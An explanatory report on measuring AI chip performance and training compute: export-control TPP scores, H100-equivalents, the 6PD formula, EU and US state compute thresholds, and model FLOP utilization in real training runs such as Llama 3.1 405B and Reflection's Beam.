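The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, needs one score for chips that support different number formats. Its total processing performance (TPP) is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

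where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Peak speeds already count each step as two operations, so TPP is simply the dense peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. The calculation is repeated for every format the chip supports, and the highest result is the chip's score.

The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. It scores the same in BF16 because it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The A100 scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which controls apply. The rules also cover chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of silicon area is high enough. The Institute for Progress says the H100 and H200 are at almost ten times the threshold, presumably referring to this lower limit.

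TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the score unchanged. Each GPU in a GB200 scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4, and so counts as 2.53 H100s in all three formats. The score rises only if halving the bits more than doubles the speed. Each GPU in a GB300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, which raises its score to 60,000.

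The table compares the results, in H100s per chip. The FP4 column divides by the H100's FP8 speed.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | FP4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | 0.32 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | – | 0.28 |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | – | 2.33 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2.53 | 2.53 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| GB300, per GPU | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.58 | 3.79 |
| Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 | 17.7 | 8.84 |

Some analysts define H100-equivalents by TPP, so two totals in "H100e" are not always in the same unit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divides each chip's TPP by about 15,800 and leaves out any chip with a TPP below 4,000, a limit set just under the A100's.

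Epoch AI's publications don't all seem to use the same basis for conversion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 950 at half an H100 and about a seventh of a B300, which implies that a B300 is worth about 3.5 H100s. A standalone B300 is worth 2.3 H100s in 8-bit performance and 3.4 in TPP, so the paper appears to use TPP or something close to it. It concludes that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. With the same numbers of chips, the 8-bit ratio would make that somewhat under 20 times.

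The Institute for Progress argues that TPP can mislead in comparisons across chip generations because it treats speeds in different formats as interchangeable. The GB300 gets its higher score even if its owner never uses FP4. TPP can also understate how much useful work chips do. A developer who moves a training run from FP8 to FP4 on GB200s without harming the model could get up to twice as much useful work from the same chips, with no change in their TPP.

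Training compute totals in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's data, are by contrast not adjusted for number format, according to the dataset's notes. One FP4 operation counts as much as one FP16 operation. If a 90-day run used FP4 instead of FP8 and performed operations twice as fast, its training compute in the database would double, but the size of its fleet in TPP would stay the same.

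### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI uses TPP to measure how much performance buyers get for their money. For each quarter, it adds up the TPP of all the AI chips sold and divides by what they cost:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

The data cover 24 chips, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

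Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, a GB200 gives 1.76 times the performance per dollar and a GB300 gives 2.33 times. The GB300's lead over the GB200 comes entirely from FP4. The two are equally fast in FP8 and the GB300 costs more, so rating it in FP8 would reduce its performance per dollar to about 1.55 times the H100's, below the GB200's. GB300s made up more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so this change would lower that quarter's average by about 18% and also reduce the growth rate.

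In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e has 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Amazon's Trainium2 has 4.38 times. These figures are hard to compare with Nvidia's because Epoch prices the chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while its Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside buyer would get less performance per dollar than these figures suggest. Epoch also uses a single price for most chips across all quarters, although real prices vary with the customer and the size of the order.

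### Other ways to compare chips

Analysts can also compare chips by price, power, memory bandwidth or measured speed. On paper, the ratio of a GPU in a GB200 to an H100 ranges from 1.4 to 5, depending on the measure. The price ratio uses a GB200 price of about $37,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Basis | GB200 GPU relative to H100 | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.4 | How much a company has invested |
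| Rated power | 1.7 | How much electricity the chips need |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | How fast they can run models when memory is the limit |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.5 | How much arithmetic they could do |
| Peak FP4 speed against FP8 | 5.1 | How much they could do if all the work suited FP4 |
| Measured speed | Depends on the job | How long a particular job takes |

Comparing companies by spending can misrank their computing power. By Dean's estimates, Microsoft spent $32 billion on AI servers in 2024 and gained 800,000 H100e, while Google spent $22 billion and gained a million. Google got more for its money because it makes its own chips. Electricity use can also mislead when comparing chip generations, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

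Memory bandwidth matters most for running models. The H200 has the same H100e value as the H100 but over 40% more memory bandwidth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 also has 20% more bandwidth than the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed to sell to China. The B30A has about half the performance of a B300, but its TPP is still much higher than the H200's. Officials might therefore worry more about the B30A if they want to limit China's ability to train models, and more about the H200 if they are concerned about its ability to run them. For inference, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips.

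Measured speed comes closest to what most people want to know, but it applies only to the model, software version and cluster tested. It can also differ from what a chip's specifications suggest. By its specifications, the Ascend 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performs only 60% as well as an H100. Most chips have not been tested on the same workload, and results can be out of date a year later because the software has improved.

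Epoch AI argues that peak speed is the single most useful measure because "the basic purpose of AI chips is to perform computer operations". Peak speed is also easier to find than the alternatives. Makers publish it for most of their chips, while prices are often confidential and measured speeds are scarce. An analyst can apply the same rule to an A100 from 2020 and a TPU from 2026, and anyone can check the result against a datasheet.

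Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Real performance also depends on the software, the model's design, the network, and how quickly data moves within and between chips. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes counting operations as "only half the story", the other half being how well the chips transfer data. These problems largely cancel out when comparing two fleets of similar chips doing similar work. They are more serious when one company trains on Nvidia racks and another on its own chips, or when one fleet is several years older than the other.

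## How the compute of one training run is calculated

An analyst can calculate the compute of a training run in two ways. One is to count the arithmetic operations needed to train the model, based on the model's size and the amount of training data. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Both methods give a total in FLOP, and the totals should roughly agree for a well-documented run.

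### Counting operations

For most language models the count reduces to a short formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is the total compute in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training, with repeated tokens counted each time. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes $D$ about 10 trillion.

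The 6 comes from counting the operations one layer performs for one token. A layer with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs has $N \times M$ weights. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the layer multiplies each weight by one input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4.2 million weights, so it needs 8.4 million operations per token. Everything else in the layer adds about 0.1%.

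The backward pass, which sends the error back through the layers and calculates how to change the weights, does two more matrix multiplications of the same size, so it needs four operations per weight. The forward and backward passes together need six. Changing the weights takes a few more operations, but only once per batch of many tokens, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* ignores them for large batches.

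The formula is less accurate when some parameters aren't used in multiplications. An embedding table, for example, stores a list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary, and the model only looks them up. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had 210 million parameters, 62 million of them in embedding tables, and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The detailed count is $7.0\times10^{18}$ FLOP, but the formula gives $9.5\times10^{18}$, which is 36% too high. Leaving out the embedding tables lowers the formula's estimate to $6.7\times10^{18}$. In models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables hold too small a share of the parameters to affect the estimate much.

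Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text, causes the opposite error, because the comparisons take operations but have no parameters of their own. They take more operations as the text gets longer. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, which a footnote defines as having many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any real model passes that test, since the threshold for a context of 8,192 tokens is only about 700 parameters. The footnote appears to misstate the usual condition, which compares the context length with the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it.

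For a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ is the number of active parameters, because only some of the experts process each token. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, using about $6.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Counting all 550 billion parameters would give a figure ten times as high and wrongly place the run far above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

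Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Another has six times as many parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took slightly more than half as much compute.

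### Counting chip-hours

The Commission writes the hardware method as

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed and $U$ the utilization. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

Many developers publish only chip-hours or chip-days, which already combine $N$ and $L$. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days on V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Epoch AI's *Estimation* turns this into a total by assuming 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization:

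$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25\times10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Both assumptions can be wrong. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Utilization is harder to estimate because it depends on the cluster and the software. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. The Commission assumes 50% for a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, and gets $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. At 30%, the total would be 40% lower. The Commission allows developers an error of 30% either way, so the choice of utilization could put an estimate outside the permitted range. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it knows enough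 about the model.

The hardware method is still useful when a developer keeps the size of its model secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also suggests using it as a first pass to find which models need a more careful calculation. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

Published totals can also use different units. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Others use petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which people often round to $10^{20}$.

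### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both methods on it. The model has 405 billion parameters and no mixture of experts. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, puts the training data at 15.6 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times 4.05\times10^{11} \times 1.56\times10^{13} \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta gives the same total. Its model card also lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. Meta trained in BF16, for which the H100's dense peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have done

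$$3.084\times10^{7} \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \approx 1.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Dividing the first total by the second gives a utilization of 35%. The card also lists 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 together, and using that figure by mistake, which is easy to do, would give 27%.

But Meta measured utilization higher than 35%. Lockwood's notes include speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 38% to 43% of the peak, from a presentation by Pavan Balaji of Meta.

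Attention probably explains part of the gap. NVIDIA calculates that training this model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens takes $2.17\times10^{16}$ FLOP, or $2.65\times10^{12}$ per token. That is 9% more than six times 405 billion parameters, or $2.43\times10^{12}$, and attention would add about that much. Including the extra 9% raises the run's total to $4.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP and its utilization to 38%, the bottom of Meta's range. The correction grows with sequence length. In a training stage with sequences 16 times as long, attention would take more operations than the rest of the model.

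The remaining gap is probably time when the GPUs made no progress. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Meta describes tens of thousands of GPUs waiting while the system saved a copy of the model, or while the whole job started or shut down. Meta's speed figures presumably exclude these pauses, but its GPU-hours would include them. At an average of 400 trillion FLOP/s, $4.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP would take 28.7 million GPU-hours. That leaves about 2 million GPU-hours, or 7% of the total, for pauses, work repeated after failures, and perhaps later training beyond the 15.6 trillion tokens.

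### Why the chip and the number format don't change the count

The operation count depends only on the model and the data, so the same training run needs $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP on any chip, but faster chips finish it sooner. With 16,384 chips at 35% utilization, the run would take about 245 days on A100s, 77 on H100s and 31 on the GPUs in GB200 systems.

In practice, the chips may do more arithmetic than the formula counts. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a developer short of memory can discard them and recalculate them later. If the developer recalculated everything, the chips would run the forward pass twice and do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Both the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude the extra operations. The Forum does so because they save memory but don't improve the model's capabilities. Excluding them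 also keeps totals comparable, since otherwise a model trained on chips with little memory could appear to have had a third more training.

Both bodies also count an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 operation. The Forum argues that capabilities depend mainly on how many operations a developer uses, whatever their precision. Nvidia's test of FP4 against FP8 supports this, since the two versions of the model performed about equally well after training on the same amount of data. If operations were counted in proportion to their bits, as in the US export rules, the FP4 version's training compute would be little more than half that of the FP8 version.

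Analysts who use the hardware method need to know the number format. If a developer trained in FP8 on H100s and an analyst assumed BF16 at the same percentage utilization, the analyst's estimate would be half the true total.

### What counts as training

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Developers may also use models to write training data, known as synthetic data, and they abandon some experiments. The table compares the Forum's principles with the Commission's rules for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

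| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Include | Include |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No explicit rule | Include |
| Synthetic data | No explicit rule | Include, unless the data are public |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Exclude abandoned versions | Exclude if they yield only lessons for people |
| Training of separate teacher or reward models | No explicit rule | Exclude |
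| Safety tests and other evaluations | No explicit rule | Exclude |
| Models made by combining others | Include all parts if the developer then trains them together | Include all parts |
| Accuracy | Approximations may change the total by less than 5% | Estimates may be off by 30% |

By NVIDIA's count, the basic formula, $6PD$, leaves out about 8% of the operations for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's accuracy requirement allows an error of this size, but the Forum's does not.

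The Commission's rule on synthetic data could have a larger effect. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on a token takes six. If the model generating the data is the same size as the one being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. That is over three times the compute used to train on the token.

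In reinforcement learning, the model must generate answers before it can learn from them. The formula $6PD$ leaves out the compute used to generate these answers. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which seems to include this compute.

Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. But a developer could presumably lower its official total by publishing the data it had generated.

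Some of these rules apply only to the most powerful models. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. Epoch AI's database counts compute for pretraining and later training, but not for synthetic data. The same model can therefore have several correct totals, so a comparison of two models needs to use the same rule for both.

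### The legal thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute is greater than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold through delegated acts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

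Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission uses a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model may also take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

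California's threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition lists no exceptions, unlike the Commission's, and doesn't mention synthetic data. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on changing who has to comply as the technology develops.

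New York will use the same definition from January 1, 2027, when its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect. The wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Lawmakers originally planned to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, but they dropped the cost test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

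At $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the EU threshold for systemic risk and well below the threshold in the two states. Including or omitting attention, or changing utilization by a few percentage points, would not alter either conclusion. The counting rules matter for models much closer to a threshold. For instance, a model estimated at $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP could be above $10^{25}$ if the estimate is too low by the full 30% that the Commission allows.

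### Objections to a single total

Pretraining used to account for 90–99% of training compute, so how a law treated the rest made little difference. In a 2025 article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that this has changed and that a single total for training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

Adding up all the operations used to train a model gives them equal weight, even though some training improves a model much more per operation than other training. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult math problems. Part of that gain comes from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, but Epoch AI thinks the same amount of training compute would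 have achieved almost nothing as further pretraining.

The totals also leave out work that ends up in the model indirectly. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Training reward models can also take a lot of compute. The Commission excludes the training of both teacher and reward models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not.

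Epoch AI's third objection is that giving a trained model web search or a programming environment lets it do more without changing its training compute. OpenAI's o3, for example, performs much better with tools.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter that regulators can use to decide which models to examine, leaving the choice of safety measures to later tests. A developer can estimate the compute before training, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. A compute threshold also mostly spares small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive, and it is hard to evade, because cutting compute usually makes the model worse. Epoch AI largely agrees on these advantages and expects that the most capable models will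 still be those trained with the most compute.

Heim and Koessler also think the details of the calculation matter little while training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about two months of growth. This is a good argument for identifying the largest runs, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is just below a legal limit.

Unlike the EU and the two states, they want to count only pretraining. They found that later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That reason has weakened, since Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of the pretraining compute and estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The practical objection to counting later training is stronger, because many companies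 fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each would have to recalculate the total every time. The EU's one-third rule avoids most of that work by ignoring small modifications, although a series of them could still add up to a large change.

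## How much of the peak speed training runs reach

Training runs usually reach less than half of their chips' peak speed. Engineers measure the share as model FLOP utilization (MFU), which compares the operations a model's arithmetic needs with the operations the chips could do at peak speed in the same time:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

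Training takes about six FLOP per token for each active parameter, plus some for attention, the same count used for a run's total compute. Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter dense model in BF16 at a million tokens per second. Ignoring attention, this takes $4.2\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The chips' combined peak is $9.9\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s, so the model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 42%.

To find model FLOPs utilization (MFU), developers measure only the tokens per second. They calculate the other quantities, and their conventions differ. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses one method for GPUs and another for Google's TPUs. It divides the model's operations by the full duration of a training step for GPUs, but by only the time the chips spend on those operations for TPUs. A chip that runs at 60% of peak for half of each step and then waits would have an MFU of 30% by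 the GPU method and 60% by the TPU method.

Mistakes in counting the operations can matter more. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a job on 288 of Nvidia's own GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the company's most efficient. The model compressed each token's data before passing it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as if the data were uncompressed. The corrected MFU was 18%.

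### Hardware utilization

Pedersen and colleagues found that error with a second measure, which uses counters built into the chip:

$$\text{hardware utilization} = \text{share of clock cycles with matrix circuits active} \times \frac{\text{actual clock speed}}{\text{maximum clock speed}}$$

This measure includes every operation the matrix circuits do, even those the model's arithmetic doesn't need. Its largest difference from MFU usually comes from recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which MFU doesn't count. One Nvidia team trained an 8-billion-parameter image and video model on 256 GB200 GPUs with an MFU of 26%, while the hardware counters showed 34%. Counting the recomputed operations raised the 26% to 33%.

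An analyst estimating a run's training compute under the usual rules needs the MFU. For this model, using the hardware figure would make the total about 30% too high. The hardware figure is better for checking whether chips are idle.

Recomputation also slows training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that recomputing every layer reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. MFU also falls by about a fifth, even though the chips may be just as busy.

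### What holds utilization down

Training runs fall short of peak speed partly because chips slow down under heavy load to stay within their power and temperature limits. Nvidia calculates the H100's peak speed at a clock speed of 1,830 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz on an H100 that was only multiplying large BF16 matrices. At that clock speed, the chip would reach only 74% of its peak even if its matrix circuits never paused.

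Waiting for memory costs more. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, timed each kind of work in training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on H100s:

- Large matrix multiplications took 56% of the computing time and ran at 66% to 82% of peak with Nvidia's standard library.
- Attention took 17% and ran at 35% to 48% of peak.
- Simple steps, such as rescaling numbers and updating weights, took 24%. They do so little arithmetic on each number that the chip mostly waits for memory, and they add almost nothing to the operation count.

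Together these figures imply an MFU of roughly 48% before any communication between chips. The measured MFU was 42%.

Chips have to combine their proposed changes to the weights after each batch of data, and they also exchange intermediate results if the model is split among them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts the overhead of one common method at 10–15% on 64 GPUs. Developers try to reduce this overhead by having chips compute and communicate at the same time, but the two tasks compete for the same circuits and memory. Tao and colleagues calculated that perfect overlap would speed up one of their training setups by at most 17%, but their attempt sped it up by 1%.

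Larger batches bring training closer to peak speed because the chips combine weight changes less often. On eight B300s, Tao and colleagues raised one model's MFU from 25% to 41% by making the batch 32 times as large. Beyond some size, though, a larger batch makes each token less useful for training.

Pipeline gaps arise when developers assign different layers to different chips. The chips with the last layers wait at the start of each batch, and those with the first layers wait in the middle for errors to come back. Splitting the batch into small pieces shortens the gaps. With four groups of chips and 12 pieces, each group has 12 rounds of work but the batch takes 15 rounds, so each group is idle 20% of the time. The textbook's range for idle time with four groups is 15–25%.

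Mixture-of-experts models have further inefficiencies. If some experts receive many more tokens than others, the chips holding the less used experts have to wait. Benchmarks can hide this problem. The tests in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) force an even distribution of tokens, so a real run on the same hardware could be slower. The chips also have to store and update all the experts, while MFU counts only the arithmetic of the active ones. With Nvidia's Megatron-LM software on H100s, He and colleagues measured an MFU of 42% to 49% for four dense models and 23.5% for a mixture-of-experts model.

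### SemiAnalysis's H100 benchmarks

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports SemiAnalysis's results for up to 2,304 H100s. The tests used Nvidia's benchmark scripts and training software on Nvidia's own cluster. The tests of GPT-3, an older dense model with 175 billion parameters, compared software versions on 128 H100s, with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. The Llama 3 tests varied the number of chips.

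| Model | H100s | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 software | 128 | 34% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 software | 128 | 54% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% |

In less than a year, better software made the same chips 57% faster at training GPT-3 in BF16 and 34% faster in FP8. Patel and Nishball credit Nvidia's engineers with faster matrix routines and with communication routines that use less of the chip. The cost of training in FP8 fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens, assuming $1.42 per GPU-hour. Software gains slow down, however. Training a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, became only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025.

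The FP8 percentages are shares of the FP8 peak, which is twice the BF16 peak. The December figures correspond to 782 teraFLOP/s in FP8 and 534 in BF16, so FP8 was about 1.5 times as fast rather than twice. It had been 1.7 times as fast in January, but its advantage shrank because the BF16 software improved more.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) barely fell as the clusters grew, but the batches grew too, so each chip had the same amount of work. MFU would probably fall faster if a developer added chips without enlarging the batch.

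These figures are close to a best case. Meta reported 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, but the figure drops to about 35% when all of its GPU-hours are counted. Patel and Nishball also note that MFU on one of Google's H100 cloud services was 10% below average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15–20% below average for a mixture-of-experts model. Two clusters with the same number of H100s can therefore train at noticeably different speeds.

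### Utilization in ordinary jobs and in the Beam run

Companies have little reason to publish their inefficient runs, so internal records are a useful check on published figures. Pedersen and colleagues collected data on 608 training jobs that one Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25%, and the largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged 14%. Some jobs had inflated operation counts, so the true average was probably a little lower. Many of the jobs were presumably untuned experiments. In a separate robotics project, removing a forgotten debugging setting multiplied hardware utilization by 2.5.

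The AI company Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) gives unusually full figures for a large run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, mainly in BF16, using 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% in steady operation and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

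The run restarted 103 times. Training typically resumed after about ten minutes, but it then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal utilization. In 19 cases it crashed again before it fully recovered. MFU covers only the time when training steps are running, so Reflection also reports "goodput", the share of total time spent on steps that contributed to the final model. Goodput was 77% for the whole run and 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had fixed several problems.

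Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall utilization of about 14%. The operation count gives a similar result:

$$\frac{6 \times 2.34\times10^{10} \times 2.38\times10^{13}}{6{,}144 \times 1.89\times10^{6} \times 2.25\times10^{15}} \approx \frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{2.6\times10^{25}} \approx 13\%$$

The denominator is the computation the GPUs could have done at peak speed in 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates might have assumed 40% utilization and estimated $1.05\times10^{25}$ FLOP, about three times too high and just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting racks would have made the estimate even higher, because Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job.

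MFU was even lower in later stages of training, when Reflection trained Beam on longer texts. The median was 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. But these figures probably understate how much useful arithmetic the chips did, because Reflection leaves attention out of its operation count. Attention was only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but its share normally grows with the length of the text.

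### The denominator problem

To interpret an MFU percentage, the reader needs to know which peak speed it is based on. Some developers who train in FP8 divide by the chip's FP8 peak, and others divide by its BF16 peak, which is half as high. The table shows MFU calculated both ways for two runs in 8-bit formats.

| Run | Measured speed per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
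| GPT-3 175B on H100s (Patel and Nishball) | 782 teraFLOP/s | 79% | 39.5% |
| 1.2-trillion-parameter model on B300s (Tao and colleagues) | 858 teraFLOP/s | 38% | 19% |

Either convention works if the reader multiplies the percentage by the same peak the developer used. Using the other convention's peak changes the result by a factor of two.

The gap is wider for FP4, since a GB200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "BF16 MFU" for FP4 runs on GB200s. It divides model FLOP/s by the BF16 peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s and explains that the result measures training speed rather than how busy the FP4 circuits are. By this definition, MFU could in principle exceed 100%.

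Most FP4 runs also use longer formats for some layers, so neither the FP4 peak nor the BF16 peak is exactly the fastest speed they could reach. Pedersen and colleagues instead divide a run's measured speed by an effective peak, which accounts for the time the chip needs for the operations in each format. In the earlier example of a GB200 run with 84% of its operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16, this peak is about 6,800 teraFLOP/s per GPU. At a measured speed of 1,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the run's MFU would be 15% against the effective peak and 40% against the BF16 peak.

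An Nvidia team trained a model on 6,144 GB200 GPUs in a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16, and switched to BF16 alone several times to look for bugs. Training speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the chips' peak speed is lower in BF16. Anyone looking only at MFU might have concluded that training had become faster. The result suggests that the shorter formats gave this run little or no extra speed.

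Even a BF16 figure can depend on the version of the chip. Reflection calculates MFU using the peak of a standalone B300, 2,250 teraFLOP/s, but it trained on GB300 racks, whose GPUs Nvidia rates at 2,500. With the higher peak, Beam's steady MFU would be 19% instead of 21%.

### Consequences for H100-equivalents

A ratio of peak speeds matches the ratio of actual training speeds only if both chips reach the same utilization. Otherwise the ratio needs a correction:

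$$\frac{\text{actual speed of new chip}}{\text{actual speed of H100}} = \frac{\text{peak of new chip}}{\text{peak of H100}} \times \frac{\text{MFU on new chip}}{\text{MFU on H100}}$$

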